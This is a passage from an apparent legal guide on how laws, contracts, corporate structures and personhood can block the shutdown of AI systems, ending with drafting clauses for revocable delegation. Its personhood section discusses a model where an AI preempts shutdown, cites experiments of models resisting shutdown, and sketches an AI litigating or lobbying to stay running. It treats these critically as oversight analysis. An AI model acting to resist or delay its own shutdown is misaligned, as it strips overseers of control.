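Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and repeated this to a Senate subcommittee the next day. The following week, an assistant secretary told the industry at a meeting that a second moratorium was coming, which one executive took as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July, 20 days after the injunction, the department rescinded the first moratorium and imposed another with the same scope and substance, backed by fuller reasons and a much larger record. The appeals court then treated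 the injunction as no longer in effect, because the order it blocked no longer existed. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks before it was due to expire.

In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt, writing that each step it had taken after the injunction "showcases its defiance", according to Courthouse News. He later awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit reversed both the contempt finding and the award. It accepted that the department had immediately tried to avoid the injunction's effect, but found that the injunction prohibited only the enforcement of one particular moratorium and left the department free to impose a new one, even an identical one. Judge Elrod dissented, warning that the ruling could encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders.

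The department recovered because the defect was in its explanation, which it could fix in three weeks. The companies had also argued that it had no statutory power to stop all drilling for six months. Feldman never decided that point, and the Fifth Circuit remarked that an injunction on that ground would have made "a very different case". Another agency might also face a broader injunction. The majority observed that the case for contempt would have been clearer if the injunction had expressly barred the department from working around it.

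A provider or its customers could bring the same kind of suit against an order to halt an AI system. To get a preliminary injunction, they would have to show, among other things, that they were likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Irreparable harm is easier to show the more their business depends on the system. Warning signs for a reviewer are a large industry built on the system, a stop order that covers every deployment, and a file that contains a recommendation without the analysis behind it. The agency may have a stronger argument than Interior did on one point, because copies of the same model share the same parameters, while drilling rigs differ in crew and equipment. A fault in one copy is therefore decent evidence about the others, though the agency still has to put this reasoning in writing before it acts.

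### Presumptions that the system is right

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) traces the change. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office had wanted section 69 repealed, and the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, recommended repeal in 1997 because, according to Law Gazette, prosecutions might fail on technicalities.

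The Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, when its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 such convictions in the preceding 11 years. The software was faulty, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

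In theory, a defendant could have rebutted the presumption that the software worked properly. Evidence that it might have malfunctioned moves the burden of proof to whoever relies on the software. But the records that would show a malfunction belong to the operator, and a subpostmaster facing an unexplained shortfall had little evidence beyond the shortfall itself.

A presumption like this makes the grounds for switching a system off slower to emerge, though it doesn't forbid anyone to do so. People harmed by the system keep losing their cases, and each loss can be taken as confirmation that the software works. (Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left people to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.) The operator may then defend the system long after others have lost faith in it. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office had spent more than £100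 million defending its position over Horizon. In March 2026, he complained that it was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program.

Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in early 2025, noting that fully restoring section 69 might now cover text messages and emails. It proposed covering software-generated output, such as Horizon's accounts, but not photographs, messages or breathalyser readings. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment on computer evidence to the Victims and Courts Bill, and the debate continued in March with support from the Conservative front bench, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The presumption was still in force then. One peer had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases.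 That route may be too narrow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June contain no item on computer evidence, and record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible. Anyone reviewing a British system should check for later changes.

By contrast, the proposed US Rule 707 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025) would require a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert to satisfy the reliability test that applies to expert witnesses. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The committee took up the proposal again in May 2026.

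The reviewer should search a delegation instrument for phrases such as "presumed correct", "conclusive evidence" and "taken to be correct". A requirement to certify a malfunction before anyone may intervene, like the one in Australia's Migration Act, has a similar effect, because the office must prove the fault when it is least likely to have the proof.

### Laws that restrict the regulation of computing

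Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects the private ownership and use of computational resources for lawful purposes. A government action that restricts either must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similarly worded test to laws that burden fundamental rights, and many of those laws fail it.

The Act should not hinder a Montana agency that wants to stop using its own AI system, since withdrawing public authority from a program does not restrict anyone's private computing. The Act matters when the state orders a private hospital or power company to shut a system down. The state would have to show that the shutdown was necessary and that no narrower measure would work, perhaps within hours of the first failure and with most of the evidence on the company's servers. It is unclear how much proof a court would demand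 in an emergency. Halting one function or one site would be easier to defend than halting everything.

The Act requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to develop a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. Some accounts of the Act say it also includes a shutdown requirement. A reviewer should check the enacted text, because a duty to have a policy is much weaker than a duty to keep a working means of stopping the system. A policy requirement would fit the general pattern Perez found in American state AI laws, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose but do not confer powers to interrupt a running system.

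In other states, the sign that the law might block a shutdown is a statute that protects computing, algorithms or AI in general terms and sets a standard government must meet before restricting them. This statute may be in a distant part of the legal code from the one that authorises the system.

### Whether a legislature could protect a system from removal

Congress has protected some officials by allowing the president to dismiss them only for cause. Could it protect an AI system the same way, for example by barring anyone from discontinuing the system unless a court finds that it has malfunctioned?

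For the US federal government, the answer is now probably no, at least in that form. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court sided six to three with President Trump, who had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving the kind of cause the statute required. The Court reasoned that the president must be able to remove at will those who exercise the president's executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority counted issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name as executive power when an agency uses them against private parties.

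An AI system that fines companies or refuses licences would be doing the same kind of work as a commissioner. Congress cannot put that work beyond the president's control by giving it to a commissioner, so it would be odd if it could do so by giving it to a program. This is an argument by analogy, however, because *Slaughter* concerns people who hold office, and software does not hold office.

Congress could reach much the same result by other means. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for how agencies work. A statute requiring an agency to run every application through a given system might count as procedure, and if so *Slaughter* would not obviously apply to it. Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority of commissioners before a commission acts, and either requirement could block a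 rescission. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and a commission without a quorum could not vote to repeal anything. So the reviewer should check how many members must vote for a stop and how many seats are filled.

The Court made one exception on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, when it voted five to four to uphold the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. The majority relied on the history of the first two national banks, which the founding generation had kept at a distance from politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for comparable founding-era precedents in future cases, and one would be hard to find for an automated benefits or licensing system.

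*Cook* also shows how long a procedural protection can delay a removal. President Trump announced the dismissal of Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025. Ten months later she was still in office, because the president had not given her the notice and hearing that the Court read into the statute. The Court had not decided whether there was good cause to dismiss her. A clause that gives a provider notice and a hearing before any suspension could likewise keep a faulty system running, even if the agency has excellent grounds to suspend it. *Slaughter* would not help against such a clause in state or foreign law, because it interprets the federal constitution.

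### Why a later legislature may be bound in practice

Legislatures usually can't bind their successors. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required a two-thirds vote of the House of Commons for an early election, except after a vote of no confidence. In autumn 2019 the government failed three times to get two-thirds, so Parliament passed a short Act by simple majority that set an election date. A legislature could normally do the same to a clause in an ordinary statute that forbids repealing an AI system's authority or requires a supermajority to repeal it. It could not override such a clause in a constitution, because an ordinary statute cannot amend a constitution.

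Rights that people have already acquired are another exception in American law. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a vast area of land cheaply to companies that had bribed most of its members. The next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court accepted that one legislature cannot restrict a later one's general power to legislate, but held that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had bought it in good faith. Licences or property rights granted under a statute authorising an AI system can therefore survive the statute's repeal.

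Political obstacles can keep a delegation in place for much longer than legal ones. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill reducing the regulatory power of agencies the president now controls, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress can therefore give the executive an automated system by simple majority and later need two-thirds to take it away. In a parliamentary system, the obstacle is more likely to be a crowded timetable, or ministers who don't want to give up the savings from dismissing caseworkers. A reviewer should ask who would have to vote for repeal and what each of them would lose.

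### The case for making a system hard to switch off

Some entrenchment is deliberate, and there is a respectable argument for it. People have little reason to rely on a promise that can be cancelled at will. A government might promise low inflation and then cut interest rates before an election, so many countries let a central bank set rates and make its governors hard for ministers to dismiss. People then have more reason to believe the promise, which economists call a credible commitment.

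An automated system could serve the same end. If a program selected tax returns for audit by fixed criteria and no minister could pause it, taxpayers would have some assurance that the minister could not call off an audit of a friend. The power to stop a system can also be misused. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone can press without cause, even though the sudden halt can injure riders.

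But a system whose operation is protected is still open to political pressure. The DOGE staff who cancelled the humanities grants did not need to switch anything off, because they could write the prompt. A minister who may not pause the audit program could get the same result by changing its criteria or the data it receives. To make the commitment credible, the legislature would have to bar changes to those as well, and then nobody could correct a mistake in them without new legislation.

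The comparison with commissioners and central bankers also fails. A Federal Reserve governor serves a fixed term, can explain a decision to a committee and can resign. Dismissal for cause makes sense for a person because a hearing can examine neglect and misconduct. For software, the equivalent cause would be a proven defect, and the Horizon cases show how long a defect can go unproven when the operator holds the evidence. During that time, the program repeats the same error in every similar case. The *Slaughter* majority doubted that insulation achieves its purpose even for people, observing that agencies freed from the president often become more subservient to Congress.

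In the tax example, the law needs to bind the minister, but it can do so without relying on the program. A statute could fix the audit criteria, require staff to apply them by hand whenever the program is off, and make the minister publish reasons for any pause. Switching off the program would then slow the audits without letting the minister choose whom to audit. This works less well where people can't do the job at all, such as balancing a power grid second by second. Stopping such a system abruptly could cause the harm the shutdown was meant to prevent, so the law has good reason to require an orderly handover. That justifies regulating how the operator stops the system, but not requiring the system's authority to continue.

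## Checking whether contracts, companies or legal personhood would block a shutdown

Even if no statute prevents a shutdown, the deployer's contracts may hinder one. Contracts seldom forbid a customer to switch software off. More often they require the customer to keep paying for it, or leave the provider holding records the customer needs to work without it. A few legal structures leave nobody with the power to withdraw the system's authority.

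### Contract terms that make it hard to stop

The termination clause is the first to check. In American and English law, a customer has no general right to leave a fixed-term contract just because it has changed its mind. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the customer must show a serious breach by the provider, and many contracts then give the provider about a month to fix it. These rules suit AI badly because a system can do a lot of harm without putting its provider in breach. For example, a system that meets a promised accuracy rate of 95 per cent keeps that promise even if nearly all its errors fall on disabled claimants.

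But a customer can usually switch off the system without leaving the contract. The housing-benefit office could stop sending claims to its provider tomorrow and keep paying. If the fee is $2 million a year and the contract has three and a half years left, the office would pay $7 million for a system it no longer uses, which is lawful but hard to explain to an auditor. The office is in more trouble if it has also promised to use the system, for example through an exclusivity clause or a minimum number of claims a month, because switching it off would then breach the contract even if the office kept paying. A court would probably award damages rather than order the office to keep using a faulty system, but the office may not know how much it owes until the case ends. The reviewer should therefore check separately for promises to pay and promises to use the system.

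Some providers also charge customers for leaving, by billing them for data export or help with the handover, or by reclaiming discounts given for a long commitment. The EU's Data Act bans charges for switching between cloud services from January 2027, but it does not rule out penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Wisconsin's contract for COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, shows how records can make a buyer dependent on a provider. Aniket Kesari, a law professor at Fordham University, went through the contract with his students. According to Friedland's *What Happens to Democracy When AI Makes the Decisions?*, they found that the public data fed into COMPAS effectively "lives with Northpointe", the provider (now called Equivant). The state cannot see the computations or reverse-engineer the scores, and Northpointe disclaims much of the liability if somebody sues the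 state over them.

None of these terms forbids Wisconsin to stop using COMPAS, and Friedland does not report what the contract provides on termination. But a state that stopped would struggle to work out which past scores were wrong and would have little data of its own for testing a replacement. The terms also make a state less likely to stop, because it cannot examine the scores for evidence that would justify stopping.

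A bad clause can spread from one state's contract to another's. Kesari and Jae Yeon Kim, a public policy researcher, have collected more than 2,500 state and local agreements for AI systems. Kesari told Friedland that a handful of states often negotiate the terms and others "basically sign that same contract" with small changes. In some agencies, a single official buys the system. Kesari and Kim are studying cybersecurity and privacy terms, but the same copying would spread a contract that lacks a right to terminate.

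The deployer's promises to other people matter as much as its contract with the provider. Suppose a company sells hospitals a scheduling service that depends on an AI system, and guarantees 99.9 per cent availability. If the company switches the system off because it has started to misplace urgent patients, the hospitals can treat this as an outage and claim refunds, unless their contracts exclude suspensions for safety. Loan agreements and insurance policies can contain similar promises, and a reviewer who reads only the contract with the provider will miss them.

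Many buyers control only their own connection to a model that another company runs. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets the underlying model through a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate. Both the department and the company can switch off the tool, but neither can make the model's developer correct a fault, keep an older version available, or stop the same fault in other people's products. The reviewer should write down who can stop what at each layer, because people who say "we can turn it off" often mean only the top layer.

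### Termination for convenience

US federal agencies are in a much better position. Their contracts normally let them terminate "for convenience", meaning without alleging that the contractor did anything wrong. The practice developed in wartime because the army needed to be able to cancel orders once the fighting ended.

Under the standard clause for commercial products and services, the contractor must stop work immediately when it receives the termination notice. The agency pays a share of the price proportional to the work done, plus reasonable charges that the contractor can show resulted from the termination. It does not pay the profit the contractor expected to make on the remaining work.

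Suppose an agency signs a five-year contract for $10 million and stops after a year, with a fifth of the work done. It owes $2 million for that work, plus perhaps $300,000 for the contractor's cost of cancelling its hosting. A private customer that abandoned the same contract could face a claim for the remaining $8 million, less whatever the contractor saved by not doing the work.

The right to terminate for convenience is also hard to lose by accident. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read a termination-for-convenience clause into a contract that had omitted it, because procurement regulations required the clause. If an agency terminates for the contractor's fault and a court later finds no fault, the standard clause converts the termination into one for convenience. The agency's mistake then costs it money, but the contract remains terminated.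 A contractor can object that the agency acted in bad faith or clearly abused its discretion, but this argument seldom succeeds.

But the right removes only the contractor's claim to continue. It doesn't remove a statute that requires the system or bring back caseworkers who have left. States, cities and companies have no such right unless their own law or contract provides it. The federal rules may also change. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the government has proposed rewriting its rules on terminations, so a reviewer should read the version of the clause in the contract.

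### When the provider wants to stop and the government does not

Sometimes the provider itself wants a use of its system to stop. In 2026 this led to a public break between the US military and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Department of War (as the administration now calls the Defense Department) had used special versions of Claude since March 2025. In autumn 2025 it demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might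 use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. The government had first justified the designation by asserting that the company kept such access, but later backed away from this claim. Anthropic's usage terms gave it a contractual right, but it could not enforce them technologically or switch the model off. It also had no direct view of how the department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. The department could stop using Claude whenever it chose, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help remove it.

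Even so, the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, with orders to do so "as soon as practical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic told the court that the government was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to supply it for up to six months. Another possible explanation is that the department depended on Claude. The 180-day limit does not prove that removal would take that long, but it suggests that a buyer with full legal authority and an official finding of danger still expected to need months.

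The courts have so far ruled once for each side, under different statutes. On 27 August 2026 the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misused a statute on defence procurement. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a separate 2018 act on supply chain security. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

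Neither dispute cast doubt on the government's right to stop using a product, and the district court expressly accepted that the department could choose any vendor it liked. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the department used a rarely invoked statute instead of the ordinary way of winding down a procurement relationship. Termination for convenience would have ended the department's own contracts with much less room for dispute, though it would not have stopped defence contractors from using Claude. An official who wants a system shut off quickly should keep the order to stop using it separate from any penalty for the provider, because a court may spend months on the penalty.

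The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written a standard clause on large language models that deals with the same conflict. The first draft, of 6 March 2026, would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) compares this with the second draft, of 17 June, which kept the licence irrevocable but limited it to the purposes and scope of the particular contract.

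GSA published the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, an authorised departure from GSA's procurement regulation that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several late changes, so the licence terms may differ from the June draft. Anyone signing a contract under the clause should check whether its licence paragraph still contains the word "irrevocable".

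In both drafts, the word "irrevocable" restricted the provider and left the government free to stop using the model. The final clause strengthens the government's position by letting it suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor fixed performance problems. The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the licence is still irrevocable, a provider that finds its model giving dangerous answers may be unable to withdraw it itself and may have to persuade the contracting officer to suspend it.

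The government reasonably wants this because an agency that runs a public service on a model cannot risk the supplier cutting it off over a price dispute. But an irrevocable licence also stops the provider from withdrawing a model that has a dangerous fault, and the provider will often be the first to know about the fault. The clause partly allows for this by requiring the contractor to report, within seven days, changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or degrade its performance. In that time, a system that handles thousands of cases a day could mishandle many of them.

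The clause's cost rules could also delay a shutdown. After a termination for cause, the contractor must pay to decommission the system, up to 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. In a termination for convenience the agency would normally pay, so it has some reason to keep a bad system running while it gathers evidence for a termination for cause. It can avoid this by suspending the system first and settling who pays afterwards. The provider also has an interest in a fair process. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the March draft had no cap and gave the contractor no chance to remedy the problem, and that the June draft added both.

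*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former Google DeepMind employee drew up for adoption by an AI company, covers AI used in targeting and in intelligence on individuals. The company would supply AI for these uses only through its own cloud, where it could monitor and suspend the system. It would allow copies on isolated government networks only for other purposes, and only after removing the relevant capabilities. A military customer would object that the company could then halt a system in the middle of an operation. Contracts that let either party suspend the system make shutdown easiest, but they also make the service least dependable.

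### Revocation that outsiders have not heard about

Under section 3.11 of the Restatement of Agency, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. Outsiders may still rely on this "lingering apparent authority" until it is no longer reasonable for them to believe that the agent is acting with permission.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing system has ordered steel from the same supplier for two years, and the supplier has always been paid. On Monday the manufacturer tells the provider that runs the system to stop buying. The provider has not yet switched the system off on Tuesday, when it orders another 400 tonnes. If nobody has told the supplier about the instruction to stop, the supplier can probably hold the manufacturer to the order.

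Here the provider is a person whose authority can linger. Even if the manufacturer ran the system itself, a court would probably reach the same result, because the manufacturer taught the supplier to treat these orders as its own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by programs even when no person reviewed them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's mistaken account of the refund rules. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. (The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the case helps only by analogy.)

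An AI system whose authority has been revoked usually cannot bind a US federal agency. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority. The loss therefore falls on the outsider who dealt with the system, even if they had no way of knowing that its authority had been revoked.

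A private deployer needs a list of everyone its system deals with and a way to reach them on the day of the shutdown. This is easy for a purchasing system with twelve suppliers, but much harder for an AI agent that has passed part of its task to other firms' agents, because the deployer may not know which firms are involved.

The technical permissions can also remain in force. Suppose a company's travel agent program gives a hotel-booking program a credential, a digital proof that it may act, and the booking program passes a narrower credential to a payment service. Cancelling the first credential does not necessarily cancel the second. Many credentials are self-contained, so the server that receives one checks its signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. The payment service can then keep charging the company's card until its own credential expires.

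In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a way to end an AI system's legal authority and its technical permission to act at the same time. A registry would link every AI system to an identified legal person. A machine-readable legal instrument would set out what the system may do, and software would check that instrument each time the system acted. Revoking the authority would also revoke the credentials along the whole chain of delegation, so the payment service's next charge would fail.

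Nobody has shown that this design works at scale. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a threat model (an account of how an attacker might defeat the scheme) among their open questions, and name participants outside the framework as one of its limits. A hotel that never joined, for example, would keep accepting the old credential. The registry would also attract attackers, since anyone who broke into it might be able to halt other people's systems or block a genuine revocation. For now, a deployer still has to notify parties outside the framework and cancel each credential it can find.

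### Companies and programs with nobody in charge

All these cases assume a principal who can revoke authority. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in a series of articles from 2014 that American company law might allow a company without such a principal.

To put an AI system in control of a company, a person first forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member, or owner. The operating agreement, which sets the company's internal rules, commits it to carry out the AI system's decisions. The person puts money into the company and then resigns as a member. Many state statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argues that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. The company would then continue to own property and make contracts as the software directed, and nobody inside the company could overrule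 the software.

Scholars disagree about whether this would work. Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), and worried that states competing to register companies would have little reason to forbid it.

Outsiders could still stop such a company. A state can dissolve one that does not file its reports or pay its fees, an attorney general can ask a court to dissolve one that breaks the law, and the firm that hosts the software could close the account. But a program can file reports and pay fees, and a lawsuit is slower than an order from a manager. A reviewer should check that the company always has a human member or manager who may overrule the system, and that someone else takes over if the last one leaves or dies. The same check applies to a more likely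 arrangement, a trust whose deed tells the trustees to follow a program's investment decisions, because the trustees may need a court's permission to depart from the deed.

Smart contracts can remove people from the technology as well as from the legal structure. A smart contract is a program that moves digital assets when its conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. If its developers give up the ability to change it, it becomes immutable, meaning no one can edit or delete it.

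The US Treasury tried and failed to stop one set of these programs, Tornado Cash, which pools its users' cryptocurrency so that nobody can easily tell who paid whom. In 2020 its developers irrevocably gave up control of the main contracts. In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and six users sued.

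In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. The sanctions statute lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person has an interest, but the court held that the immutable contracts are not property, because nobody can own them, control them or keep anyone else from using them. It noted that the contracts had remained available to everyone, including the North Koreans, throughout the sanctions. The court left any update of the statute to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

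The ruling interprets one statute and does not put such programs beyond the law. The government can still pursue people involved with them, and in August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The conviction did not switch the contracts off. In Perez's terms, both the technology and the authority to stop them were missing.

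An AI system is unlikely to be immutable in quite this way, because large models run on ordinary servers that somebody can shut down. Only the contract that holds the money sits on the blockchain. But if an immutable contract releases funds only when it receives the model's digital signature, shutting down the model locks up the funds permanently, so their owners will press to keep the model running however badly it behaves. This is the same problem as with the housing-benefit clause, except that no legislature can amend the contract's code.

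Many smart contracts include a pause function or a key that lets an administrator replace the code. The reviewer should ask the developer who holds that key, whether there is a delay before its use takes effect, and where the funds go if the model never signs again. The EU's Data Act, as enacted in 2023, requires a way to stop or interrupt smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. The European Commission proposed removing this requirement in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check whether it still applies.

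### Legal personhood for AI systems

If the law made an AI system a person, the system could hold authority and property in its own name. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that concern for safety is a reason to support this change. They are writing about future systems that match human abilities, make long-term plans and pursue goals that people do not share.

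Their argument models humans and such an AI system as players in a simple game, where each can leave the other alone or try to disable it. Under present law, the AI system is property, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it at any time. If the system waits, it risks losing everything it is trying to achieve, so it has reason to attack first. Humans can work this out, which gives them reason to shut the system down before it attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is each side's better choice whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight.

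Salib and Goldstein think that private-law rights could make conflict between people and AI systems less likely. An AI system that could make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for harm could trade with people. Each trade would be small, but a conflict would put many future trades at risk for both sides. They compare this to the way trade can discourage war between countries. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one animals have, would change little because it would not give either side anything to trade.

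An objection to rights of this kind is that they obstruct shutdown. In the United States, the government must normally give a person notice and a hearing before taking their property, and courts already extend this protection to companies. An AI system that owned the servers it ran on could oppose a shutdown as their owner. It could also pay lawyers to seek an injunction, as Hornbeck did over the drilling moratorium, and fund politicians who promised to leave it alone. Even a right to notice and a hearing, like the one that kept Lisa Cook in office, could give a fast system time to do a great deal before it was shut down.

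In their model, an unlimited power to shut the system down gives it a reason to resist, so a power that looks legally complete may fail when somebody uses it. The experiments in which models resisted shutdown lend this some support, although those models were working on short assigned tasks and had no property to defend. Private-law rights also don't have to include a right to keep running. Companies hold the same rights, and creditors can still sue them and courts can dissolve them.

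This reply depends on a promise that is hard to make credible, because a legislature that can grant the rights by statute can also repeal them by statute, and a system capable of long-term planning would know that. To reassure the system, the legislature would have to entrench the rights so that they were hard to withdraw, but the more firmly it did this, the more the rights would interfere with shutdown. The law might soften this conflict by giving the system a right to compensation if it is shut down, payable to a purpose it had chosen, but no right to delay the shutdown. This would reassure a system whose goals money could still advance after the shutdown, but not one that wanted above all to keep operating. The reply also assumes that the system gains more from trading with people than from taking what they have, which becomes less likely the more powerful the system is.

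The argument gives no reason to create rights for the systems that agencies and companies use to score claims or order supplies, because these systems have no long-term plans of their own to protect. A drafter can safely leave personhood out of the instrument for them. The judgement is harder for much more capable autonomous agents, for which the case for rights is still a theoretical model.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. In 2022, Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its courts and agencies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. In these states, nobody should be able to oppose a shutdown by claiming that the system itself has rights.

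However, the provider, its lenders and its customers keep all their ordinary rights to sue. Bayern's company probably falls outside these laws too, because the legal person is the company, which state law has always recognised, and the software only makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by also barring AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers, but it might not cover an operating agreement that names no manager and commits the company to do what the program decides.

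## Writing a delegation that can be revoked at once

A drafter can avoid most of these obstacles by including a few sentences in the original delegation instrument, before anyone depends on the system. Some belong in the regulation and others in the contract with the provider, and all would need adapting to local law. For the housing-benefit office, they might read as follows:

### Keeping people able to decide

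The regulation should permit the office to use the system without requiring it to:

> The Director may use the System to decide the matters listed in Schedule 1. Nothing in this regulation requires anyone to use it.

This wording replaces "eligibility shall be determined by the system", which left caseworkers with no power to decide. It needs the second sentence because courts occasionally read "may" as "must" when people's rights depend on someone using the power. The drafter should also check that no definition makes the system mandatory again.

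Caseworkers need a power of their own:

> Any caseworker whom the Director authorises may decide any matter in Schedule 1, whether or not the System is operating. During a suspension, every time limit for a decision doubles.

The first sentence is modelled on Britain's Social Security Act. The longer time limits address deadlines that only a computer can meet. In a benefits office, the longer limits should come with interim payments, because claimants still have to pay rent while they wait.

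Schedule 1 should be a closed list:

> The System may decide only (a) whether a claimant's income is below the limit and (b) the weekly amount of an award. The Director may remove an item by notice, but only an amendment to this regulation may add one.

Without a closed list of what the system may do, its authority can grow unnoticed, as it can under Australia's Migration Act. A phrase such as "matters relating to housing benefit" would let the office start using the system to recover overpayments without anyone's approval. The list is therefore designed to make adding an item harder than removing one.

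### Ending the authority

The contract should control what the provider passes on:

> The Provider may not let another AI system or firm take part in a decision without the Director's written consent, which must name that system or firm. The Director may withdraw consent at any time. Any authority the Provider has passed on ends when its own authority ends.

The contract should say that when the provider's authority ends, so does the authority of any agent the provider has delegated work to. Without this clause, the director might revoke the provider's authority and find that another firm's document-checking agent is still rejecting claimants' payslips. The clause doesn't end that agent's technical access, so the contract should also require the provider to keep a list of credentials and cancel them within, say, an hour of revocation.

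The revocation clause itself can be short:

> The Director may suspend or revoke all or part of the System's authority at any time and without cause by signing a written notice. The notice takes effect when the Director signs it. The Provider has no right to earlier notice, a hearing or time to remedy a fault.

The last sentence prevents the kind of delay that kept Lisa Cook in office for ten months. The words "in part" matter because a director who can only stop everything may hesitate to act when just one function is harmful.

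In the United States, a federal agency allowed to act "without cause" would still have to give adequate reasons if sued. Congress can go further by leaving the decision to the official's own judgement. One statute let the head of the CIA dismiss employees whenever he deemed it "necessary or advisable" in the national interest. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review such a dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, although they could still hear constitutional claims. Similar wording in an AI statute would probably defeat most suits like Hornbeck's over the drilling moratorium.

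A federal statute should also exempt suspensions from the procedure for repealing a rule:

> The notice, comment and delayed-effect requirements of section 553 of title 5, United States Code, do not apply to a suspension. A suspension lasts until the Director lifts it in writing.

The exemption has to be express, because a later statute cannot override the Administrative Procedure Act by implication. An agency cannot exempt itself by regulation, but it can provide in the regulation that the system may operate only while no suspension notice is in force, and take public comments on that provision along with the rest. When the director later signs a notice, the agency has a good argument that it is applying its rule and not amending it.

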